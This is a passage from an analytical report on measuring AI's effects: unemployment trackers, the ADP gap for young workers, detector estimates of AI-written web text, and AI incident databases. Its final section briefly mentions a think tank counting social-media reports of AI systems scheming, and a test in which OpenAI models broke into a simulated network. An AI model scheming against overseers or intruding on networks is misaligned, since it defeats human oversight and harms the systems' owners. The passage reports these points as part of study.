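At 30 percent in each group, the same 10-point gap would appear as 4 points. At 50 percent, it would disappear because both groups would contain the same mixture.

The formula assumes that scoring errors are unrelated to employment, meaning that wrongly scored occupations fare the same as correctly scored ones with the same true exposure. Errors of this sort shrink a gap but cannot create one, while errors related to employment can. For example, AI might have no effect on jobs, but raters might wrongly class some technology jobs as exposed. If these jobs made up a fifth of the "exposed" group and employers were cutting them by 15 percent after over-hiring during the pandemic, the tracker would show the exposed group 3 points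 behind, entirely because of the over-hiring.

California's occupation codes alone produce many errors. The drop-down list uses broad codes from an old government dictionary of job titles, and a single code can cover many modern occupations. Hyman and colleagues give each code the average score of its occupations, weighted by how many Californians work in them. Code 219, "Computing and Account-Recording Occupations", includes bookkeepers (0.80) and general office clerks (0.58), but also 261,000 stock clerks and order fillers (0.18). Its average is 0.53, above the 0.49 needed for the high group, so the tracker counts a laid-off stock clerk with this code as highly exposed. About 20 percent of the people employed under this code work in occupations that score below the cut-off, so the tracker misclassifies them even if every original rating is right. The share among people who claim benefits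 could be higher or lower.

Nobody has measured m1 and m2 for a whole tracker. That would require an agreed test of which occupations are truly exposed, and none exists. The errors probably also change over time. As models improve, more of the jobs that raters considered safe in 2023 become exposed, which raises m2. A tracker with fixed scores could then show a stable gap while the real gap grew.

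### What California's claims show

Hyman and colleagues found no statewide surge in claims from exposed occupations through May 2026. The high-exposure group filed 30.3 percent of claims in 2023–25, compared with 27.8 percent in 2017–19, but they report no statistically significant rise in that share since before the pandemic. The California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026), whose newest figures are for October 2026, reports that the three-month average of high-exposure claims fell from about 50,500 to 49,800 by the potential measure and from 65,800 to 64,500 by the observed one.

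Monthly changes this small are hard to interpret because claims vary so much by season. The September update reported a modest rise in high-exposure claims after seasonal adjustment, but the unadjusted figures listed with it fell by 4.4 and 9.1 percent.

Some groups show a different trend. High-exposure claims by people with a bachelor's degree rose from about 13,000 a month in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still around 16,000 in May 2026. In the San Francisco Bay Area, high-exposure claims rose by over 50 percent and stayed elevated compared with the rest of the state. High-exposure claims in the technology industries followed a similar pattern.

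The timing only partly fits AI as the cause. By July 2023 ChatGPT had been available for eight months, which gave employers little time to replace staff with it, and technology firms were laying off people they had hired during the pandemic. The average exposure of Bay Area claims had begun to rise several months before ChatGPT's release. Hyman and colleagues accept that the early increase probably had other causes, but infer from its persistence into 2026 that AI has played a role. This goes further than their evidence, since a long slump in the technology industry would produce the same pattern, and they are more careful in their list of limitations.

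Hyman and colleagues also tested the tracker on known mass layoffs. They picked six large employers that had publicly blamed AI for mass layoffs and looked at claims by their former staff. Claims ran at about 100 a week before the layoffs and then rose steeply, mostly among people from high-exposure occupations. Roughly 58 percent of those laid off filed within ten weeks. This is good evidence that mass layoffs show up quickly in the data, but it does little to show that the tracker can identify layoffs caused by AI. A company that employs many programmers would produce the same spike if it laid them off after losing a big customer. Hyman and colleagues would have needed a comparison with similar layoffs that nobody blamed on AI. They also relied on the employers' own statements about the cause.

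People who quickly find other work, or who are self-employed, often do not claim unemployment benefits. Young workers may not have earned enough to qualify, and so few of them claim that the tracker's charts leave out ages 16 to 25. People who have never had a job cannot claim. This matters because the best-known evidence of an AI effect concerns young people.

### The gap among workers aged 22 to 25

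In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) study between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms that used ADP continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. They divide occupations into five equal groups by GPT-4's exposure ratings. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the other three. More experienced workers show no comparable gap.

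A year earlier the shortfall was 15 percent. Press reports from that time give 13 or 16 percent, but those figures are not comparable with the 19 percent figure because Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated them with a statistical model that adjusts for changes at each firm. The simpler calculation has the drawback of not making that adjustment. After improvements to the data, the adjusted estimates still point in the same direction but depend more on how the model is set up.

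The study does not find widespread job losses. Across all ages, employment in its sample rose by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Young workers are falling behind mainly because firms hire fewer of them, not because more of them leave or lose their jobs. Base pay has not adjusted in the same way.

More recent dashboard figures show the same pattern. Richardson, ADP's chief economist, reported that employment in June 2026 was 0.2 percent lower than a year before in highly exposed occupations and 0.6 percent higher in the least exposed ones. For July, ADP Research reported that employment among workers aged 26 to 30 fell 2.1 percent in highly exposed jobs and rose 1.8 percent in the least exposed ones. If that continues, the gap is no longer limited to the very youngest workers.

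If the scoring errors were 20 percent on each side and unrelated to employment, the true difference would be larger than the one Brynjolfsson and colleagues report. Under the formula, their 21-point difference (a fall of 11 percent and a rise of 10 percent) becomes 35 points, with a fall of 18 percent in the truly exposed jobs and a rise of 17 percent in the others. This is not an estimate, because the error rates are invented, but it shows that random mistakes by GPT-4 are unlikely to explain the gap. A sceptic would have to argue that the jobs GPT-4 rated as exposed were going to do badly anyway.

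### The dispute over the gap

There are several arguments of that kind, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise most of them themselves. The gap shrinks when they control for the education each occupation requires, but the data can't show which of two explanations is right. Young graduates could be having a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI. Or AI could be replacing the textbook knowledge new graduates bring, in which case controlling for education removes part of the effect the researchers are looking for.

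Exposed and unexposed occupations had also diverged before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that exposed jobs had returned to roughly their earlier position by November 2022, so the later decline is more than a return to normal.

Remote work is another possible explanation, associated with Lambert and Schindler. Many exposed jobs are done at a computer and can be done remotely, which makes beginners harder to train, so employers might prefer experienced staff even if AI did not exist. Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for remote work using Lambert and Schindler's occupation-level data and report that the gap remains. This is evidence that remote work is not the whole explanation. But exposed jobs and remote jobs overlap heavily, so any estimate of how much of the gap is due to AI and how much to remote work will be imprecise.

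A fourth objection is that ADP's clients in the study are larger than average and employ a larger share of their workers in exposed occupations than the country as a whole, and that the gap is smaller in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, summarizing their revised study in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), trace the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to the Census Bureau's revision of its survey weights. They also cite Census Bureau records that show a broadly similar pattern by age and industry.

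They argue that AI is the cause because the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and because the declines are concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks. In occupations where AI mostly assists people, employment is flat or rising. Neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously produce that pattern. This is probably their best argument, but it depends more heavily on an AI monitor than the 19 percent figure does. Claude classified uses as automation or collaboration, and the line between the two is blurred. Their main results use the March 2025 release of the index, which covered only consumer use of Claude.

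Massenkoff and McCrory provide a partial check with different employment data. They compare the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30 percent whose tasks hardly ever appear in Claude's logs, such as cooks and lifeguards. Unemployment has not clearly risen in the exposed group, including among its young workers. But the share of 22- to 25-year-olds who start a job in an exposed occupation each month has dropped by 14 percent since 2022, with no such drop among older workers. This result is barely statistically significant, and the young people who didn't start these jobs may have stayed in their old ones, chosen other work or gone back to university. According to TechInformed, Anthropic corrected the chart on March 8 because the labels for exposed and unexposed workers were reversed, so readers of the first version could have got the direction wrong.

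Massenkoff and McCrory's finding on unemployment rules out a disaster but not substantial harm. They estimate that they could detect a difference of about one percentage point. Unemployment in the exposed group is around 3 percent, so a rise of nearly a third could go unnoticed. If the exposure scores misclassified 20 percent of each group, a true difference of about 1.7 points would appear as one point.

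Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), who are staff at the Federal Reserve, take a middle position. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, they describe the effects on the labour market so far as "small and somewhat mixed". They accept that there is evidence of some effect on people starting their careers and in a few narrow occupations, and they expect most of the transition to come later. They completed most of their analysis in June, before the revised Stanford study appeared. The two accounts are still compatible, because a 19 percent shortfall among 22- to 25-year-olds in some occupations can coexist with a very small effect on total employment.

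### Why a divergence does not identify its cause

If employment of programmers falls relative to that of nursing assistants, a tracker will show the same gap whether the cause is AI or the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Switching to another exposure score does not help, since programmers score highly on all the available scores. Researchers can control for other explanations one at a time, but only those they have thought of and can measure.

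The gap can also exaggerate the number of people harmed. Imagine two groups of occupations, one including programming and the other nursing, with 100 young workers each. If ten people who would once have become programmers train as nurses instead, the groups have 90 and 110 workers. The first is now 18 percent smaller than the second, though nobody is out of work, because each of the ten counts as both a loss to one group and a gain to the other. This kind of shift may account for part of the Stanford result, since total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only about 2 percent. But employment grew in every older age group, so changes of occupation are unlikely to explain the entire result.

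If AI reduced employment equally in exposed and unexposed occupations, for example because laid-off office workers competed for jobs in shops and restaurants, Massenkoff and McCrory's comparison would show no effect.

Data on which firms actually adopt AI would help. Hyman and colleagues cite Danish records in which firms that adopted AI did not significantly change their employment. But firms choose whether to adopt, and a company that is already growing or planning cuts may be more likely to do so. Firms that do not adopt AI can also lose business to those that do, and a comparison of the two groups would not attribute the resulting job losses to AI. The California Policy Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions about the California AI-Unemployment Tracker* (2026) acknowledges that the tracker cannot determine whether AI caused a particular layoff and that no existing dataset can do so definitively.

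Press coverage can miss this distinction and others. Engadget's *California launches tracker for AI-related job losses* warned that the tracker cannot establish causes, but also said that people aged 25 to 35 seemed the most vulnerable to AI-related layoffs, and women more so than men. Hyman and colleagues found no large disproportionate increase by age or gender. A group can file more claims than others simply because more of its members work in exposed occupations, which was already the case before ChatGPT.

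### What California does with the readings

The tracker does not trigger any action automatically. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2026), in *California becomes the first state to launch a tool*, calls it an early warning system that will help the state see where people may need job-search support, retraining or advice on health coverage. The announcement sets no level of claims at which this help would start. Workers who lose their jobs receive ordinary unemployment benefits of up to $450 a week for up to 26 weeks, whatever their exposure score.

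The tracker is part of the governor's response to an executive order he signed in May 2026. According to Allwork.Space (2026), the order requires state agencies to explore severance standards, support through employment insurance, retraining and worker ownership. A rise in the tracker would not put any of these policies into effect.

A threshold would be possible, but someone would have to choose it carefully. The monthly updates describe each change as within the range of recent fluctuations but don't define that range. A rule based on the statewide total would have missed the rise in Bay Area claims, while a rule based on the Bay Area would have been triggered in 2023, when AI was probably not the main cause. Such a false alarm might not matter much if it led to retraining or help with finding work, since a programmer who lost her job to high interest rates can use that help too. It would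 matter more for a measure aimed at AI itself, such as a severance requirement for companies that automate jobs. The state would then need evidence of how individual employers had used AI, which neither the claims nor the exposure scores contain.

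## Estimating how much of the web is written by AI

Much of the web is public, so outsiders can repeat studies of online text, unlike studies of Claude's conversations or ADP's payrolls. But web pages rarely indicate whether a person or a language model wrote them, so researchers rely on AI detectors, which are classifiers that estimate whether AI wrote or heavily edited a text. Recent estimates of AI's share range from 10 percent to about 50 percent, largely because the studies count different pages.

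### How the studies sampled the web

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, uses pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that takes a snapshot of the public web about once a month. The researchers sampled 490,000 random English-language pages, 10,000 from each of 49 snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. They ran each page through Open Pangram, a free detector from the company Pangram that gives a score from 0 (entirely human) to 1 (entirely AI), and counted every page that scored at least 0.2. In July 2026, 10 percent of pages met that threshold. Each snapshot includes old pages as well as new ones, and among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, the share was 35 percent.

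Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled only new pages from the Internet Archive, which runs the Wayback Machine. For each of 33 months between August 2022 and May 2025, they aimed to collect 10,000 addresses that the archive had first saved that month, with no more than one from any site. They kept the longest paragraph of each page and dropped the page if that paragraph had fewer than 100 words or was not in English. Pangram v3, a commercial detector, then estimated what fractions of each paragraph were human, AI-assisted and AI-generated. The researchers classified each page by whether these fractions passed a threshold, but do not report its value. By mid-2025, about 35 percent of new pages were classified as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

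In October 2025, the marketing firm Graphite published a higher estimate in *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*. It ran a detector from the company Surfer on a Common Crawl sample of dated English articles and lists of at least 100 words. Graphite gives the sample size as 43,000, but Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) gives it as 65,000. The firm found that AI-written articles overtook human-written ones in November 2024. Its estimate is still far below a forecast in a 2022 Europol report, cited by Axios, that AI would produce 90 percent of online content by 2026.

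| | Pages | Detector | Counts as AI if | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues, all pages | English, any age | Open Pangram | score is at least 0.2 | 10%, July 2026 |
| Pew Research Center, dated pages | English, dated after ChatGPT's release | Open Pangram | score is at least 0.2 | 35%, July 2026 |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English, newly archived, one per site | Pangram v3 | AI-generated or AI-assisted | about 35%, mid-2025 |
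| Graphite | English articles, by date | Surfer | over half the text is AI | just over 50%, November 2024 |

Graphite replaced this study in May 2026 with *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, which averaged the results of three detectors over 55,400 articles. AI's estimated share of articles was on average 3.3 percentage points lower than in the first study and has stayed near 50 percent since early 2025.

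### Why 10 percent and 35 percent answer different questions

The 10 percent figure covers all existing pages, which is what a company needs to know about if it trains a language model on a Common Crawl snapshot. Someone who wants to know how people produce text today needs the 35 percent figure, because it covers only pages published since ChatGPT came out.

The two figures can both be right. In a sample of 1,000 pages, 740 might be older than ChatGPT and 260 newer. If the detector flags 35 percent of the newer pages and wrongly flags 1 percent of the older ones, it flags 91 newer pages and 7 older ones, or about 10 percent of the total.

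Nobody knows whether a quarter of pages are that new, because only 10 to 15 percent carry a publication date in their code. A sample of 10,000 therefore contains at most 1,500 dated pages, and not all of those are from after ChatGPT's release. Dated pages are also unlikely to be typical, since blogs and news sites usually date their pages and shops often don't. Pew Research Center acknowledges that its 35 percent figure applies to dated content, not to the web as a whole.

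AI's share of existing pages can also keep rising after its share of new pages levels off. If AI writes half of all new articles each year, AI-written articles will gradually make up a larger share of the archive. The plateau Graphite found therefore doesn't contradict the rise Pew found.

### How a detector arrives at a score

The *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes how Pangram trained an early detector. Pangram started with texts by people and had language models write a "mirror" of each, a text with closely matching content. For a traveller's review of a hotel in Lisbon, the mirror might be another review of the same hotel at the same length. Because both texts cover the same subject, the detector has to learn differences in wording and structure rather than which topics AI often writes about.

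During training, the detector reads a text and produces a number. A program compares the number with the correct label and adjusts the detector's internal settings to reduce the error. Most examples soon become too easy to teach the detector anything. Emi and Spero therefore ran it on a large pool of human texts, collected the ones it wrongly flagged as AI-written, had language models mirror those, and trained it again on these harder pairs.

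Open Pangram is a newer model that estimates how much AI contributed to writing or editing a text, so a score of 0.2 does not mean a 20 percent chance that AI wrote the page. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) treats scores below 0.16 as human, scores from 0.16 to 0.63 as AI-edited, and higher scores as AI-generated. Pew's cut-off of 0.2 therefore includes most of the AI-edited range, and a page that a person wrote and a chatbot tidied up can count the same as one that a chatbot wrote from scratch.

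### Correcting the flagged share

Researchers can estimate how often a detector mistakes human writing for AI text by running it on pages from before ChatGPT. Hardly anyone was publishing AI text then, so nearly every flag is an error. Open Pangram flagged about 1 percent of Pew's pages from 2021 and 2022, so its false positive rate on those pages is roughly 1 percent.

Researchers can then find the prevalence by rearranging the formula from the health ministry example: flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence).

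Multiplying out the last term and moving the false positive rate to the left gives

flagged share − false positive rate = prevalence × (sensitivity − false positive rate)

and so

prevalence = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Suppose Open Pangram catches 90 percent of AI pages. If it flags 10 percent of all pages and has a false positive rate of 1 percent, the true share of AI pages is 9/89, or 10.1 percent. A sample of 10,000 pages would then contain about 1,011 AI pages. The detector would catch 910 of them and mistakenly flag 90 human pages, so the missed pages and the false positives would almost cancel out. If the false positive rate were 3 percent, the true share would be 7/87, or 8.0 percent.

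Bestvater and colleagues report the flagged share without this correction. Sampling error hardly matters here, because a random sample of 10,000 pages estimates a 10 percent share to within about 0.6 percentage points. A larger sample would not remove the uncertainty about the detector's mistakes.

The 90 percent sensitivity is an assumption, and it is probably too high. *IdeaLens* (2026) tested the same detector, under its research name EditLens, on 19 collections of AI-written documents and found that it caught 82 percent on average. With that sensitivity, Pew's 10 percent becomes 11.1 percent. The detector caught none of 200 texts that had been "humanized" to disguise AI writing. If such disguise is common on the web, the flagged share is lower than AI's true share, and the size of the gap can't be estimated from tests on ordinary AI text.

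### Why the figure for government pages means so little

In Pew's 2026 samples, Open Pangram flagged 0.76 percent of pages on .gov, the domain of American government sites. With a false positive rate of 1 percent, the formula gives an impossible prevalence of −0.3 percent, so all the flags could be mistakes.

The 1 percent false positive rate may be too high for .gov sites. In 2021 and 2022 the detector flagged only 0.2 to 0.4 percent of .gov pages in each half-year. If the false positive rate is 0.3 percent, the formula gives a prevalence of about 0.5 percent. But the 2026 figure comes from only 669 pages. The detector flagged about five of them, and a 0.3 percent false positive rate would produce about two by itself. The evidence that AI is writing government pages therefore rests on about three extra flagged pages, which could easily be chance. The .gov figure was also 1.72 percent in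 late 2024, more than twice the 2026 figure, and officials probably haven't stopped using AI since then.

The same problem barely affects .com pages, where the flagged share rose from about 1 percent before ChatGPT to more than 9 percent in 2026. Even if the false positive rate had doubled, most of that rise would remain.

### A much larger study with corrections

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. Their statistical model corrected for false positives, using separate rates by language, text length, domain and the number of other sites linking to the page's site. They estimated that 23.6 percent of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The figure was 32.8 percent for pages only in English and 5.8 percent for .gov pages.

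Visokay and colleagues' English figure is more than three times Pew's, even though both studies used Open Pangram on the same archive, a month apart. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, and AI text is about twice as common on long pages as on short ones. They also added an allowance for AI pages that the detector misses. They calculate that without the length filter, the detector would flag 13 to 19 percent of English pages. Even the lower end of that range is three points above Pew's 10 percent, although they write that the range "brackets" it. Differences in the cut-off score, or in how each team extracted text from the pages, might explain the rest of the gap.

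Visokay and colleagues also found a higher false positive rate than Pew, 4.5 percent on English pages from before 2022 compared with roughly 1 percent. The rate was 5.2 percent on .com, 3.4 percent on .gov and 28.5 percent on pages that mixed English with another language. False positives clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates sometimes set off the detector. To check that the flags were errors, the researchers ran Pangram 4, the company's newer commercial detector, on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, neither among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged. A false positive rate therefore applies only to a particular combination of detector, cut-off and type of page, and a researcher who borrows a rate from another study can get the wrong answer.

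Visokay and colleagues' correction is also incomplete. The corrected estimates still put AI text at about 2 percent of pages in December 2021, and at nearly 5 percent for one group of sites in 2019, when there was almost no AI text on the web. The estimated increase of about 22 percentage points since 2021 is therefore more reliable than the estimated level, and some of the 5.8 percent for .gov is probably error. They report 17 percent for non-English pages, but this is much less certain because Open Pangram detected only 36 percent of non-English AI text in tests.

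They also used a second detector, Binoculars, on pages containing English. Binoculars was not trained on labelled examples. It measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models, so it should make different mistakes from Open Pangram, and on old human pages it did. But on the web it performed hardly better than chance, and it flagged only 8 to 13 percent of the recent pages that Open Pangram flagged. The final estimate therefore depends mainly on Open Pangram.

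### Whether two figures of 35 percent confirm each other

Pew Research Center says its 35 percent can be compared with the 35 percent that Dolezal and colleagues found, but the two figures cover different periods, so the match could be a coincidence. Pew's figure averages pages from December 2022 to July 2026, including those from early 2023, when AI text was still rare. Dolezal and colleagues' is a monthly figure for new pages at the end of their study, in mid-2025. If AI's share of new pages was growing, Pew's figure for the newest pages alone must be above 35 percent.

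Dolezal and colleagues' sampling probably also raised their figure. They took one page per site, which gives a plumber's website as much weight as a national newspaper's. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 27.5 percent of pages on the least-linked sites contain AI text, compared with 11.6 percent on the most-linked ones. Dolezal and colleagues also required a 100-word paragraph, which favours longer pages.

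Both studies used Pangram detectors, so a mistake in how the company trains its models could affect both results. Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram and Pangram 4 make overlapping errors. On one set of AI texts, Pangram 4 missed 36 percent of the texts that Open Pangram missed, but only 4 percent of those that Open Pangram caught. They left Pangram 4 out of their model because including it would have counted much of the same evidence twice. They did not test Pangram v3, the version that Dolezal and colleagues used, but it may well make some of the same errors.

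Pew Research Center's own check has this weakness too. Pew compared Open Pangram with Pangram 3.3 on 62,370 pages, and the two agreed on 96 percent. But most pages were human-written, so even unrelated detectors would agree on most of them. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.61. If the two detectors flagged similar numbers of pages, these figures imply that each failed to flag more than a third of the pages the other flagged. Pew also chose the 0.2 cut-off to bring Open Pangram's results close to Pangram 3.3's, so the similar totals are partly a result of that choice.

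A detector can estimate a total accurately and still wrongly accuse an individual writer, because errors on individual pages can cancel out in the total. Visokay and colleagues describe a case from October 2026 in which the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The story's author denies using AI, and the dispute was unresolved when Visokay and colleagues wrote about it.

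Comparing detectors from different companies is a better test. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Russell and colleagues used GPTZero, a rival detector, to check 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human. GPTZero's label differed for 108 of the articles labelled AI and 10 of those labelled human. If GPTZero were right every time, more than a fifth of Pangram's AI labels in the sample would be wrong. But Graphite found similar trends with Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks, each of which wrongly flagged less than 2 percent of about 15,700 articles from before ChatGPT. Although Graphite looked only at articles, its results are stronger evidence of a large rise than two matching figures from Pangram detectors.

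### How a detector can produce a false trend

New language models can make AI text harder to detect. Suppose AI's true share stays at 10 percent and the false positive rate at 1 percent. If the detector's sensitivity falls from 90 to 70 percent as people switch to newer models, the flagged share falls from 9.9 to 7.9 percent, and AI writing seems to decline.

Pew's word counts show how quickly a sign of AI writing can become less useful. Bestvater and colleagues counted words that AI models use often, such as "delve" and "tapestry", in pages published after ChatGPT's release. The frequency of these words rose from about 12 to 26 per 10,000 words between early 2023 and early 2024, and has barely changed since. The frequency of em dashes, however, more than doubled between early 2024 and early 2026. Newer models may use words like "delve" less. Someone tracking AI text by those words alone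 could have concluded that it stopped spreading in 2024.

Many articles are neither purely human nor purely AI, because people now use AI to outline, draft, rewrite or edit (Axios, *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*, 2026). Detectors catch more of this text when AI has changed more of it. In *SnapJudge* (2026), the Open Pangram model caught 6 percent of texts in which AI had polished a tenth of the sentences, but 76 percent of texts that AI had rewritten. Suppose 20 percent of pages have some AI editing, and their writers switch from light polishing, which the detector catches 10 percent of the time, to full rewrites, which it catches 75 percent of the time. The flagged share of pages would rise from about 3 to 16 percent, even though the number of people using AI hadn't changed.

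Human writing can also change. *Style as a Confound* (2026), a study of academic writing by non-native English speakers, found that AI detectors react to how much a human editor has polished a text, as well as to who wrote it. If people start writing in a more polished style, or pick up phrases from chatbots, a detector may flag more of their work. Pages from before ChatGPT can't be used to measure this effect because they predate the change.

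The final figures in Visokay and colleagues depend heavily on how the detectors' error rates are assumed to change over time. Their main model assumes that the rates changed only once, after 2021. In a small trial, they let the false positive rate drift gradually instead. This fitted the data about as well but showed AI text declining towards the end, to between 9 and 22 percent depending on how much drift they allowed. A rise in flagged pages can mean more AI text or more false alarms, and it's impossible to tell which from the flags alone. Their finding that AI text has spread faster since January 2025, at 8.1 percentage points a year instead of 4.6, is uncertain for the same reason.

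Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by repeatedly testing detectors on new texts whose authors they know. Graphite had GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 write 2,000 articles each. The detector Pangram missed 3.5 percent of the articles by Gemini and 0.35 percent of those by each of the other two models. No one edited these articles, so they were probably easier to detect than much of the AI text people publish. It is harder to be sure that a recent text was written by a person. Researchers could commission essays written under supervision, but that would be slow, and the essays may not resemble ordinary web pages.

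### Accuracy, diversity and harm

Dolezal and colleagues also tested whether the spread of AI text was making the web worse. They asked 853 people, nearly all American, about six possible effects. For each effect, they measured something related to it in every monthly sample and checked whether that measure correlated with AI's estimated share. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least as strong as the one observed if the two were unrelated.

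| As AI text spreads... | People who agree | Measure | Correlation with AI's share | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The range of ideas shrinks | 61% | Similarity of meaning | 0.47 | 0.004 |
| False information becomes more frequent | 75% | False claims | −0.19 | 0.27 |
| Writing becomes artificially cheerful | 72% | Positive pages | 0.56 | 0.0003 |
| Articles link to fewer sources | 70% | Outbound links | −0.12 | 0.48 |
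| Text gets longer but holds less | 61% | Repetitiveness | −0.02 | 0.89 |
| Individual styles disappear | 83% | Similarity of style | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The 75 percent figure for false information may be wrong, because the printed shares of agree, disagree and neutral answers to that question add up to 110 percent.

Only the results on ideas and cheerfulness were statistically significant. AI pages were 33 percent more similar to one another in meaning than human pages were, and scored about twice as high on average for positive sentiment. But these comparisons mix different kinds of site. Advertisements are cheerful and alike whoever writes them, so if AI text is mainly marketing, the same differences would appear even if AI wrote just as human marketers do. To rule this out, Dolezal and colleagues would have needed to compare AI and human pages of the same type. AI's share also rose over time,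 so anything else that changed steadily over those months would correlate with it.

The result on accuracy is weak evidence that AI text is harmless. The language model GPT-4o-mini extracted up to five factual claims from each page, and 50 people checked them against reliable sources. Each checker handled five articles, so they covered at most 250 articles over 33 months, or seven or eight a month. An error rate based on so few articles varies a lot by chance, so the study could miss a real decline in accuracy. The result on style is also inconclusive. With 33 monthly samples, a measured correlation of 0.24 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.1 to 0.5.

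Even a perfect count of AI pages would not measure harm. It would count a flood warning translated by AI the same as medical advice invented by AI. Dolezal and colleagues list similar benefits, including help for non-native speakers and summaries of complicated documents. The count also ignores how many people read each page. Graphite reports that AI-generated articles largely do not appear in Google or ChatGPT, and suspects that they attract fewer readers than human ones. An unread page can't mislead readers, though it may still enter the training data of a future language model. To measure harm to readers, researchers would need to know which pages people saw, whether those pages were wrong, and what people did as a result.

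## Counting AI incidents from news reports and social media posts

Incident databases collect reports of events in which AI injured, defrauded, defamed or otherwise wronged somebody, and they increasingly use language models to find or sort those reports. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, runs one of the best known, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Another, the AI Incident Database, relies on submissions from the public. Both draw mainly on the news. In April 2026 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, published a count based on social media instead, having searched posts on X for signs of AI systems scheming.

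### How the OECD monitor reads the news

When the OECD launched its monitor in 2023, it described the incidents that reach the media as "only the tip of the iceberg". The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, and an AI hazard as one in which it could plausibly lead to harm. Harm includes injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws protecting labour and intellectual property, and damage to property, communities or the environment.

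The news comes from Event Registry, a commercial service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same happening into "events". About 1,000 events a day carry an AI-related tag such as "machine learning" or "facial recognition". GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, reads a summary of each of these events and discards the ones that seem unrelated to any incident or hazard. The larger GPT-4o then sorts the remaining events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news.

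The two models next classify the individual articles, and the event takes the most common label. If GPT-4o labelled an event an incident but two of the event's three articles are classified as hazards, the event becomes a hazard. A third model, o3-mini, writes a title, a summary and details such as the type of harm and the people affected. It also compares each new event with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor and decides whether to merge it with any of them. The pipeline runs daily on events from the previous one to four days. Articles that appear later are likely to become a separate event, so coverage of a lawsuit or a follow-up investigation can add a second entry for the same harm.

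Using a cheap model first saves money but loses some incidents. If each model catches 90 percent of the incidents it reads, the two together catch 81 percent, because GPT-4o never reads the events that GPT-4o mini discarded. False positives could matter even more, because only about 10 of the 1,000 daily events become entries. If the models wrongly accepted 0.5 percent of unrelated events, about half of the entries would be mistakes. The methodology contains no estimate of either kind of error, and it gives the daily output as around 10 in one place and 30 in another. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* put the average for 2025 at about 330 a month, which fits the lower figure.

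### What the monitor treats as an incident

In early December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 19,500 incidents and hazards. A model writes a short explanation for each label, so questionable labels are easy to spot. The hazards for December 1 included a former OpenAI researcher's warning that AI could wipe out up to $500 trillion in asset values, and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre into orbit. One incident from that day combined real attacks on Canadian government networks with a British test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated company network. According to the explanation, the test had caused "realized harm". The Canadian attacks apparently also had a separate entry that day.

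Many of that day's other entries were less contentious. They included AI-generated photographs that started rumours about two Korean actors, and a police officer charged after allegedly using an AI licence-plate reader to track her ex-husband's car. The explanations also refer to categories such as "complementary information" and "beneficial use", which do not appear in the published methodology, so the OECD has probably changed its instructions to the models since writing it. Such a change can alter the count, just as a new classifier can alter the results of Anthropic's Economic Index.

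The total also includes potential harms as well as actual ones. At an earlier date, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor, so more than a third of the entries described harm that had not happened. Researchers who need a count of actual harms therefore have to filter the entries again. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of AI incidents and corporate disclosures, combines three databases and uses a language model to re-examine the OECD events missing from the other two. The model keeps an event only if harm occurred and an AI system was part of the cause, and it rejects ordinary spyware and IT failures. *AI Harmonics* (2025) used a different database because its analysis depended on who had been affected, which the OECD's automated labels often recorded inconsistently.

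### Why the count can rise while the share falls

In a January 2026 conference talk, *AI incidents analysis and trends*, the monitor's team said that the number of reported incidents was rising but their share of all AI-related news events was stable. By December the monitor's website stated that the share had gone down.

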